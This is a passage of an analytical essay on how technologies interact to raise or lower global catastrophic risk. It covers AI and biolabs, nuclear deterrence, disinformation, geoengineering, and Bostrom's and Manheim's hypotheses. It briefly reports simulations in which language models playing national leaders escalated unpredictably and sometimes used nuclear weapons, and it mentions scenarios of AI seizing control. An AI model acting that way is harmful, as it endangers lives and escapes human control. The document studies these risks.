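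Lack of practical skill may explain part of the gap, but *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that flawed plans also contributed. The paper draws on the notebooks and AI conversations from the 2025 laboratory trial. For one task, the original analysis counted 56 participants with AI as completing the planning stage. Only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which made practical skill look like the main barrier. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the practical part could have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

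A repeat of the trial with current models might therefore find a larger effect. But 17 people had a workable plan and still failed, so practical skill probably matters too. Automation may eventually reduce the need for that skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its breakdowns, and its demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Turner notes that this doesn't show a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

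The danger also depends on how many people try. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely and led five times as many people to try, there would be seven times as many successes. A trial can't measure the number of attempts, because the researchers recruit the participants. The extra people don't need to mean any harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* raises the concern that AI will bring in hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories that lack good safety practices. Most of the additional work will benefit medicine, and most laboratory accidents are minor, but each newcomer adds another chance of a serious mistake, as with the unilateralist's curse.

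### AI and nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after a surprise attack. States protect that ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could help a rival find them, because it can combine images and signals from many sensors much faster than human analysts can.

A small improvement in finding weapons could greatly change the balance between two countries, even if neither builds another warhead. Suppose a country has 40 hidden launchers, and its rival has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 40 is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, so an attack would almost certainly provoke retaliation. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99%, the chance of destroying all 40 rises to 67%.

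A country that fears its rival could destroy its missiles might prepare to launch them as soon as it received a warning, even if the rival could never carry out such an attack. False alarms would then be much more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles after detecting sunlight reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was a mistake, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An automated system without that common sense might have passed the warning on.

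In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which five language models played the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence about real wars, since the models are now old and governments have given no sign of letting one make such a decision. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not cover AI that searches for submarines or advises a leader in a crisis.

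Automated systems have raised dangerous false alarms, but the claim that AI will undermine deterrence is contested and rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Submarines are hard to detect through seawater, and a defender could use AI to plan better routes and decoys. A better warning system might also recognise reflected sunlight instead of mistaking it for a missile launch.

### AI and the institutions that would respond

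To stop an epidemic, a government needs people to believe that it is happening and to follow advice. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found in 2022 that Covid infections tended to be lower where people trusted the government and one another. This doesn't prove that trust prevented infections, but a government that nobody believes will plausibly struggle to contain a disease. If AI damages trust, it could therefore make an engineered virus more dangerous without helping anyone to create it.

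AI has made convincing fakes easy to produce. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online, and American share prices briefly dipped. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Institutions coped in both cases, with officials and journalists quickly exposing the fake.

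In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But persuasive models can also correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that a conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

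The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a much worse outcome in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, in which fakes become so common that people lose any shared way of checking what is true, and even messages from friends and relatives become hard to trust. She argues that this could happen but doesn't measure whether it is happening. It would also be difficult to separate AI's contribution to a loss of trust from other causes. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to about 22% in 2024, and most of that fall came long before language models.

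### The double catastrophe

Geoengineering might create danger even if people adopt it to reduce the danger of global warming. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) examines a scenario in which geoengineering makes an already terrible disaster worse.

First, governments spray reflective particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, which keeps temperatures steady. They continue to emit carbon dioxide, so the particles hold back more and more warming. The particles fall out within a few years, so aircraft have to keep replacing them. As long as society functions, everyone has a strong reason to keep the flights going.

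Then a pandemic or a nuclear war destroys humanity's ability to continue the programme. If a broad coalition of countries ran it, only an enormous disaster could stop it this way. Baum and colleagues point out that the Second World War would not have been enough, nor would the First World War and the 1918 flu together, because the United States and other industrial countries kept most of their technical abilities.

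Once the spraying stops, temperatures rise by about 2°C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when Baum and colleagues wrote. The survivors are probably living in isolated farming regions and running out of fuel and fertiliser. People have farmed by hand for most of history, so they might manage in a stable climate, but now the right crop for a region changes every few years. The scientists who could have predicted next year's weather are gone, and even if the farmers guess correctly, they may not have the right seeds.

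After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities might block the sun and make the temperature plunge. The temperature would then climb rapidly as the smoke and the reflective particles cleared.

Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, most obviously through a worldwide failure of food supplies, but they think the survivors might adapt and rebuild. They describe their account as exploratory and say that almost nothing is known about how a society that had already collapsed would cope with such rapid warming.

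The scenario alone does not show that geoengineering would be a mistake. Baum and colleagues compare the chance that civilisation is permanently destroyed with geoengineering and without it. In a simplified version of their comparison, *q* is the chance of a disaster large enough to stop the spraying, and *d* is the additional chance that civilisation never recovers from that disaster because of the sudden warming. If no such disaster happens and nobody sprays, climate change alone permanently destroys civilisation with probability *r*. Assuming that uninterrupted spraying removes the climate risk, geoengineering is safer when (1 − *q*)*r* is greater than *qd*. If *q* were 5% and *d* were 10%, geoengineering would be safer as long as *r* was above about 0.5%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of *q*, *d* or *r*.

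Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that such abrupt warming is less likely than most writers had assumed. About 92% of the particles would still be in place a month after the spraying stopped, and half would remain for over eight months. The air and oceans also take time to warm, so temperatures would not have risen much if spraying resumed within a few months. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* suggests a longer window of a year or two for restarting.

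Parker and Irvine estimate that even a very large programme would cost about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. Several countries could afford to keep spare aircraft and take over if another stopped. The warming after a stop would also depend on the size of the programme. About half of it would arrive in the first decade, so stopping a programme that was holding back 0.4°C would add about 0.2°C in that decade, close to the fastest rate expected under an optimistic plan for cutting emissions.

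This is a good answer to worries about terrorism or a change of government, but a weaker one to Baum and colleagues, because Parker and Irvine expect a well-designed system to survive "all but the most extreme catastrophes", and the double catastrophe begins with an extreme catastrophe. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (2021) concludes that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, but that avoiding the worst dangers of geoengineering would require nearly perfect governance for decades.

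The double catastrophe remains hypothetical, since no country has used geoengineering to control the world's temperature. Volcanic eruptions have shown that particles in the stratosphere cool the planet and that the cooling wears off. But an eruption is a single burst, so scientists can learn little from it about what would happen if spraying stopped after decades. People already depend on other remedies, such as synthetic fertiliser, which solved a shortage of usable nitrogen. Roughly half of humanity now eats food that farmers could not grow without it.

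### Interactions that reduce danger

One technology can also protect people from the dangers of another. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020. Moderna designed a vaccine within days, and the first volunteer received a dose in March. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that Covid vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year of use. The ability to read and write genetic material made this speed possible, and the same ability might help someone build a virus.

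AI could make vaccine design faster still, but design took only a few days of the roughly eleven months between the genome's publication and the first authorisations. Trials and manufacturing took most of the rest, and AI would have to speed those up to make a large difference.

Better detection may help more. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in sewage to look for unfamiliar viruses, and AI can help them sort through the results. If an outbreak doubles every five days, detecting it 30 days earlier lets a government respond when it is one sixty-fourth the size. The government loses this advantage if it takes those 30 days to decide whether the warning is credible.

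Satellites have made nuclear weapons less dangerous in one respect. From the 1960s they let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos, which helped the two countries agree to limit their missiles in 1972. But satellites that can find every mobile launcher could tempt a country to strike first. So whether an interaction between technologies is good or bad can depend on how countries use them, for example to check a treaty or to plan an attack.

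### Hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk

Some researchers divide global catastrophic risk into four parts. A hazard is an event or process that directly threatens harm, such as a pandemic. Vulnerability is the property of a society that determines how large a catastrophe the hazard causes. Amplification is how the damage grows beyond the direct impact. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal for six days, which cost billions of dollars in trade. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change, like the warming that geoengineering would hold back.

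How much one technology amplifies the danger of another depends partly on how closely people and places rely on one another. The physicists Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam suggest imagining 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties them all together, each ladder becomes much less likely to fall, but if one does fall, they all will.

Suppose each of 100 separate ladders has a 1% chance of falling in a given year. On average, one ladder falls each year, and there is practically no chance that all 100 fall at once. Now suppose the ladders are tied together and the whole row has a 0.1% chance of falling each year. The average number of ladders that fall drops to 0.1 a year, but about once in a thousand years all 100 fall together. Someone who watched the ladders for a decade would probably see none fall and think that tying them together had been a complete success.

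World trade similarly makes local famines rarer, because a country with a bad harvest can buy grain from abroad. But a disaster that hits several major exporters at once could leave many countries hungry, especially if frightened governments stop exporting. The world also relies on a few staple crops and on machinery that few people know how to build. This increases output in normal years but leaves fewer alternatives in bad ones. That problem is central to David Manheim's argument about fragility.

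The four-part division makes it easier to see what each interaction changes:

| Interaction | What it mainly changes | What people have observed | What is still an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and biology | Hazard | Large gains on computer-based problems, and little or no gain in the 2025 laboratory trial | AI enabling someone to start a pandemic |
| AI and nuclear deterrence | Hazard | False alarms from automated warning systems | AI making a first strike attractive |
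| AI and public information | Vulnerability | Convincing fakes, and persuasive models that are less accurate | Distrust so great that institutions cannot respond |
| Geoengineering and global collapse | Latent risk | Temporary cooling after volcanic eruptions | Rapid warming that prevents recovery |

The division sorts causes and does not provide probabilities. Its categories also overlap. Distrust makes a society vulnerable to an epidemic, but it could also amplify one that has already begun. The division is still useful because a list of hazards would leave out geoengineering that was working perfectly, or a food system that had never failed.

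### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to AI. Most writers on existential risk have worried about what she calls decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden catastrophe. A familiar example is a superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible. She argues that AI could also cause an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some further event makes it collapse irreversibly.

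In the decisive case, a single system reaches almost everything and nothing can check it. In the accumulative case, many ordinary systems damage different parts of society, and damage to one part weakens others.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and nobody knows which news to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments are busy with emergencies at home and no longer trust one another, so they can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

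The scenario is a plausible account of how harms could reinforce one another, but its trigger, blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario would be a clearer example of accumulation if a much smaller event, of a kind that societies survive today, were enough to cause the collapse.

She considers the objection that a collapse of this kind would not be an existential catastrophe, because many civilisations have collapsed and humanity has always carried on. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies and daily life everywhere.

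Her reply explains why a collapse might spread around the world, but not why it would be permanent. Covid killed well under 1% of humanity, and most economies recovered within a few years. Connections between countries can also speed up recovery, as when one sends another food or vaccines. Latent risk is a better reason to fear a lasting collapse. People have used up most of the easily reached coal and oil, so survivors who had lost modern technology might be unable to industrialise again. That is also speculative, since survivors would inherit plenty of scrap metal and many books.

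No known interaction between technologies has caused a catastrophe near existential scale. Nuclear war is probably the clearest case where amplification could cause at least a global catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than five billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, mostly because smoke would ruin harvests in countries where no bombs fell. Such a war would still leave survivors, and nobody has shown that they could not rebuild.

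Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that the accumulative account is too complicated to be useful, since nobody could track so many small harms or predict their combined effect. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it matches how the world works. She calls for researchers to simulate how these harms interact, and for regulators in different sectors to share information and look for signs that society is approaching a threshold. Addressing decisive risk, by contrast, would require central control over the most advanced AI.

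A realistic theory can still be impossible to test, and Kasirzadeh does not try to say where the thresholds are. But people could check one of the account's claims, that society fails to recover fully between disruptions. Suppose each disruption does 10 units of damage and society repairs 8 of them before the next. If society collapses at 100 units, it will do so at the 46th disruption, even though that disruption is no worse than the first. If it repairs all 10 each time, it will never collapse.

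In many complex systems, recovery slows as a tipping point approaches, so researchers could track how long power grids, markets and public trust take to recover from shocks of similar size. Lengthening recovery times across several of these systems at once would support the accumulative account much better than a growing list of harms would. If recovery times were stable or getting shorter, the harms could still be serious, but there would be less reason to think they were adding up to a collapse.

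## Does continued technological progress lead to catastrophe by default?

Schmachtenberger thinks it does. He holds that rivalry combined with exponential technology will "self terminate", and he writes on Civilization Emerging that any civilisation that leaves the underlying causes in place will do so "inexorably". His usual argument relies on the doubtful premise that harm grows as fast as power.

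The conclusion can rest on the much weaker premise that every year brings at least a fixed chance, however low, that rivals will use their most dangerous technology or lose control of it. The probability that humanity survives then shrinks towards zero over time, even if harm doesn't accumulate and nobody wants a disaster.

Schmachtenberger also expects the chance of catastrophe to persist because, as he says of exponential technology in Civilization Emerging's *How Not to Go Extinct*, "we cannot put it away". Even if every state dismantled its nuclear weapons, people would still know how to build them, and each later generation would have to decide again not to.

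### How risk adds up over time

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays at *r*, the probability of surviving *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. At 0.2% a year, the probability is 82% after a century and 14% after a millennium. If the risk is small but varies from year to year, the probability of survival is about *e*^(−*X*), where *X* is the sum of the yearly risks. Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if that sum grows without limit.

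| What happens to a yearly risk of 0.2% | Survival for 100 years | Survival for 1,000 years | Survival indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doubles every 50 years | 65% | Practically 0% | 0% |
| It stays the same | 82% | 14% | 0% |
| It falls to a half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 87% | 62% | 0% |
| It halves every 50 years | 90% | 87% | 87% |

When the risk halves every 50 years, the yearly risks add up to no more than 0.002 × 50/ln 2, or about 0.144, however long humanity lasts. With the slower decline in the third row, the yearly risk eventually becomes tiny, but the sum still grows without limit. The sum therefore stays limited only if the risk falls fast enough.

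"Inevitable" extinction is also less alarming than it sounds, because the size of the yearly risk matters far more to anyone alive than whether extinction is eventually certain. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would make extinction inevitable too, if their yearly risk never changed. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the natural risk of human extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. At exactly that rate, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 600,000 years, compared with about 350 years at a risk of 0.2% a year.

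A person can be certain of catastrophe only if they are certain that the risk will persist. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the risk will stay at 0.2% a year or halve every 50 years should put the chance of indefinite survival at about 43%. The historical record is consistent with quite different levels of risk. The world has gone 81 years since 1945 without a man-made global catastrophe. The chance of this was 85% if the yearly risk averaged 0.2%, and 44% if it averaged 1%. Only much higher risks, such as 5% a year, fit the record badly.

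Anyone who argues that catastrophe is the default therefore needs a reason to expect risk to stay high or rise. Bostrom looks for that reason in technologies people may invent next, while David Manheim looks for it in what they have already built.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back after drawing it. It has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

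He illustrates the idea with nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how hard a bomb would be to make. If it had taken only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass, Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep the method secret without revealing it to them, and somebody else would have found it anyway. Governments might have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed. In reality the material for a bomb is hard to get, though not because anyone planned it that way.

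The hypothesis itself is more careful than the image. It is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. A world in that condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
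- **Limited global governance.** There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are involved.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. This threshold is a global catastrophe but falls short of extinction. Bostrom chose it to identify disasters bad enough to justify drastic measures against them. He defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes.

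He also does not argue that the hypothesis is true. He considers that an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation might avoid catastrophe by leaving the default condition in time.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
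| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | A great many actors have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up | Greenhouse gases that warm the world by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in the belief that it is safe | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" |

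Whether a technology creates a type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. If five fairly skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a virus that killed billions, one such group would be enough to cause a catastrophe. And if anyone could destroy a city, even one willing person in ten million would mean about 800 attackers.

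Type 0 covers honest mistakes. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. The Castle Bravo test in 1954 yielded the equivalent of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the expected 6 million or so, because its designers had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. A similar error in the 1945 calculation could have led to human extinction.

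Bostrom counts a disaster as type 0 only if well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead too. Better coordination would not have helped, so type 0 is not meta existential risk. Types 2a and 2b closely match the arms races and overused commons in the definition of meta existential risk. Type 1 matches only in part. Almost everyone wants to stop the apocalyptic residual, so the main difficulty is catching its members, although states would have to cooperate to do that everywhere.

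Bostrom's argument also doesn't need exponential growth, because one black ball is enough. If each major invention has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being black, the chance of at least one black ball is 9.5% after 100 inventions and 63% after 1,000. If the share of black balls is fixed and above zero, that chance approaches 100% as inventions continue. But nobody knows the share, and it could be zero.

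### Can anyone tell whether the urn holds a black ball?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) doubts that anyone can test the hypothesis in the usual way. He points out that even inventing a cheap device for wiping out humanity would show only that such a device was possible, not that people were almost bound to find it. The hypothesis concerns all the technologies anyone could ever develop, far more than anyone can examine.

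A long record of safety is weaker evidence against future catastrophe than it seems. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to pull the oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once someone learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could set the whole surface alight. Until then, the inhabitants would have had no reason to suspect the danger. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example does not depend on the details.

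Some people argue that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that very few of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, while someone who understands chemistry or biology can go directly to the dangerous ones. Ordinary expertise doesn't protect much against surprise either. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

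Nielsen also argues that the urn metaphor is flawed because a ball's colour can change, which makes the hypothesis less bleak. How dangerous a virus is depends on people's immunity, and how dangerous fire is depends on building materials, fire brigades and laws. A technology that would have been a black ball in 1900 might be a grey one in 2100, or the reverse. Treating inventions as independent draws leaves this out, so the 63% above could be far too high or too low even if the one-in-a-thousand figure were right for the first draw.

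Nielsen proposes the Friendly World Hypothesis as a rough opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this, as he once did, but he now doubts it.

Strictly speaking, both hypotheses could be true. Future technology might be almost certain to kill a billion people by default and still very unlikely to end civilisation. This matters because much of the published criticism of high risk estimates is about extinction. Ord's claim that humanity faces unprecedented existential risk, at about one in six this century, has critics who think he overestimates the two largest dangers. One of them breaks extinction by an engineered pandemic into five steps:

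| Step | The critic's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible | 1% |
| Making it becomes feasible within a century | 10% |
| Somebody makes and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in every major country | 10% |
| Medicine fails to produce a remedy in time | 10% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives two in a million, compared with Ord's one in thirty. The result is extremely sensitive to the inputs. If every step had a probability of 50%, the product would be about 3%, close to Ord's figure. The critic offers the numbers to make the disagreement clear, and doesn't ask anyone to take them very seriously.

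Some of the reasons behind the critic's conditions are good. To leave only 7,000 survivors, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity. And as biological skills spread, they reach many more people who want to cure diseases than who want to cause them. But a pandemic could kill 15% of humanity without meeting most of those conditions, so someone could accept all of this reasoning and still think Bostrom's hypothesis is true.

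The critic's estimate for AI, 0.05% over a century, has held up less well. It is based on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century, partly because AI systems at the time had weaknesses, many of which developers have since overcome. But raising that chance to 100% would only double the estimate, to 0.1%. Most of the disagreement is about whether such an AI would have the power and motive to take control, and whether it would keep control.

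### The fragile world hypothesis

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball. He proposes a fifth type of vulnerability, in which useful technologies accumulate until the whole system fails. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. This develops Schmachtenberger's second generator function, in which complicated systems consume the complex ones beneath them.

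A system becomes more fragile as it depends on more parts. If a system needs all of its *N* parts, and part *i* fails in a given year with probability *F*ᵢ, independently of the others, then the system fails that year with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *F*ᵢ), where ∏ is the product over all parts. With 100 parts that each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the system has about a 9.5% chance of failing, which is about 95 times the chance for any one part.

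Manheim uses farming as an example. A family farm once depended on the family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and it could borrow from its neighbours if one of these failed. A modern farm may also depend on satellite positioning, computer chips from a distant factory and software on somebody else's servers. If the servers go down, a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is left, and the neighbours can't help because they use the same servers.

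For fragility to keep growing, Manheim needs three assumptions, and he says that the hypothesis fails if any of them is false:

- In at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
- People keep finding uses for their growing wealth, so they never have so much to spare that resilience becomes cheap.
- Weak points stay hard to find, so some failures come as a surprise.

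Growing fragility would lead to global collapse only if three further conditions were met. People must be unable to go back to simpler systems, for instance because they have scrapped the old machines and lost the skills to use them. Failures must be rare enough for people to build far beyond what they could maintain or replace. And failures must spread from one system to another, or have a common cause.

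The common cause is essential, because independent failures are fairly easy to guard against. If each of the 100 parts had an equally reliable, independent backup, a part and its backup would fail together only once in a million years, and the yearly risk for the whole system would drop from 9.5% to 0.01%. Carmakers thought they had this kind of protection because they bought metallic paint from several suppliers, but those suppliers all bought pigment from a single factory, which the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down. In later research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing companies, 12–13% of direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the supply chain.

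The pigment factory is good evidence that people can miss a dependence even when they are looking for it. It is poor evidence of collapse, because carmakers kept making cars despite a temporary shortage of certain colours.

Manheim raises a more serious counterexample himself. Computer components fail all the time, but large computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to keep working when parts fail. He replies that such networks can tolerate only the faults their designers expected. A forest has many species that can do roughly the same job, so a disease that kills one leaves the others, but a computer's backup is usually an identical copy with the same flaws. Spectre, a family of security flaws announced in 2018, affected processors from several competing manufacturers because all of them had used the same trick to make their chips faster.

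The reply shows that designed resilience has limits, but not that those limits get worse over time. If a system grows from 100 necessary parts to 1,000 and each part becomes ten times as reliable, its chance of failure stays at 9.5%. Engineers have sometimes improved reliability much faster than they added parts. A modern airliner has far more parts than an early passenger plane and is much less likely to crash.

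Manheim's argument from incentives is stronger. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion, and its failure would cost everyone else $9 billion. A backup that removes a 1% chance of failure is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the company, so the company won't buy it at $50 million. Resilience is a public good, and companies underinvest in it for the same reason they pollute too much. The fragile world therefore fits the definition of meta existential risk, even if the actors in it aren't rivals.

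Manheim also thinks moderate care could make things worse. A company that fixes its frequent small failures gets fewer warnings, builds something more complicated on top, and has a bigger failure later. This is plausible, but until the bigger failure happens, such a company is hard to tell apart from one that is simply succeeding. Manheim identifies a real tendency and a real reason why markets don't correct it, but he doesn't show that the tendency must end in collapse, or that a collapse would be permanent.

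### Can growth make the world safer?

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, argued that risk may rise and then fall as a society gets richer, as some kinds of pollution have. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the argument in two stages in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

They begin with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Stopping progress in this world would freeze the risk at its present level, and a constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Going back to the technology of 1924 would not help for long either, because humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Faster progress can't reduce the chance of survival. It shortens the dangerous period if advanced technology eventually becomes safe, and otherwise makes no difference because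 catastrophe is certain at any speed.

This depends on all technologies speeding up together. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, protective tools and policies improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the acceleration can cut the probability of survival to zero.

In the second stage, a planner decides how much consumption the world should give up for safety. The yearly risk is δ̄*A*^α*x*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. The constant δ̄ scales the risk, while α and β set how strongly it responds to *A* and *x*. Better technology raises the risk unless people sacrifice more consumption. While the world is poor, the planner sacrifices nothing and the risk rises. As the world grows richer, extra consumption adds little to people's lives and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future,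 so the planner spends heavily on safety and the risk falls.

Whether it falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, γ is 1.5 and a person's well-being is 2 − 2/√*C*, where a consumption level *C* of 1 makes life barely worth living. Raising consumption from 4 to 16 raises well-being from 1 to 1.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 2. Rich people would therefore lose much more by dying than they could gain by consuming more.

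If γ is exactly 1, well-being can rise without limit, and the risk falls only in inverse proportion to time. This is the slow decline in the third row of the survival table, so catastrophe is certain even with ideal policy. If γ is below 1, the risk never falls below some positive level. Estimates of γ are usually above 1, which supports the hopeful case, but they are based on how people treat ordinary changes in income and health, and may be a poor guide to how a very rich civilisation would treat the risk of extinction.

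Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world with perfect policy in which technology grows at 2% a year. The yearly existential risk is now about 0.1%, peaks in roughly 25 years at a little under 0.2%, and then declines slowly. Even with perfect policy, the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. The 65% is not a forecast, because they chose some of the inputs to make the illustration clear.

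They also consider whether the danger might come from making discoveries, as in Bostrom's urn, rather than from living with the results. In that case, stagnation is safest. If progress continues, its speed may not affect the total risk, because drawing a hundred balls in a decade is no riskier than drawing them in a century. But if running many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster progress can be riskier. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and could easily be high.

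For meta existential risk, the weakest part of this argument is its assumption that the planner has no rivals. Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the Kuznets curve appears unless something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents it. An online commenter on an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. The Cold War supports this objection, since both superpowers expanded their arsenals in the 1950s and 1960s while growing much richer.

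The model gives a rough idea of how much coordination matters. Suppose the world consists of ten equal countries, and each counts only the benefits of safety to its own citizens. Together they act as if humanity's survival were worth a tenth of its real value. In the model, this delays serious spending on safety by about 80 years, lets the yearly risk climb to almost 1%, and cuts the chance of indefinite survival from 65% to roughly 10%. The risk still falls eventually, so selfishness alone doesn't make catastrophe certain. An arms race would be worse, because a country that spent more on safety would also fall behind its rivals.

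Growth can also make people richer while increasing threats faster than protection. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, treats extinction risk as depending on dangerous capability and defensive capacity. The market rewards capability more than defence because the benefits of defence go mostly to other people, including rivals and those not yet born. If that is right, which parts of the economy grow matters more than how fast the whole economy grows.

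### How much must a time of perils assume?

The astronomer Carl Sagan described humanity as passing through a "time of perils". In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) defines the time of perils hypothesis as the claim that existential risk will stay high for several centuries but drop to a low level if humanity survives them. He thinks the hypothesis is probably false.

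In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) first assumes that existential risk stays constant. At 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries on average, and halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century. At 2%, the expected future is 49 centuries, but halving this century's risk still adds only half a century, because there is less risk to remove. In this model, a high risk is therefore no reason to think that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, though people who believe the risk is very high often draw that conclusion. Thorstad argues that across a range of assumptions, high risk significantly weakens that conclusion.

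The time of perils hypothesis could rescue the conclusion, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. At 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two perilous centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten and a 1% chance of surviving twenty. If the risk then falls 200-fold, to 0.1% per century, the chance of lasting another million years is still only about one in 22,000. At 0.01%, that chance is 37%. A long future therefore requires the risk to fall roughly 2,000-fold within a few centuries and stay that low.

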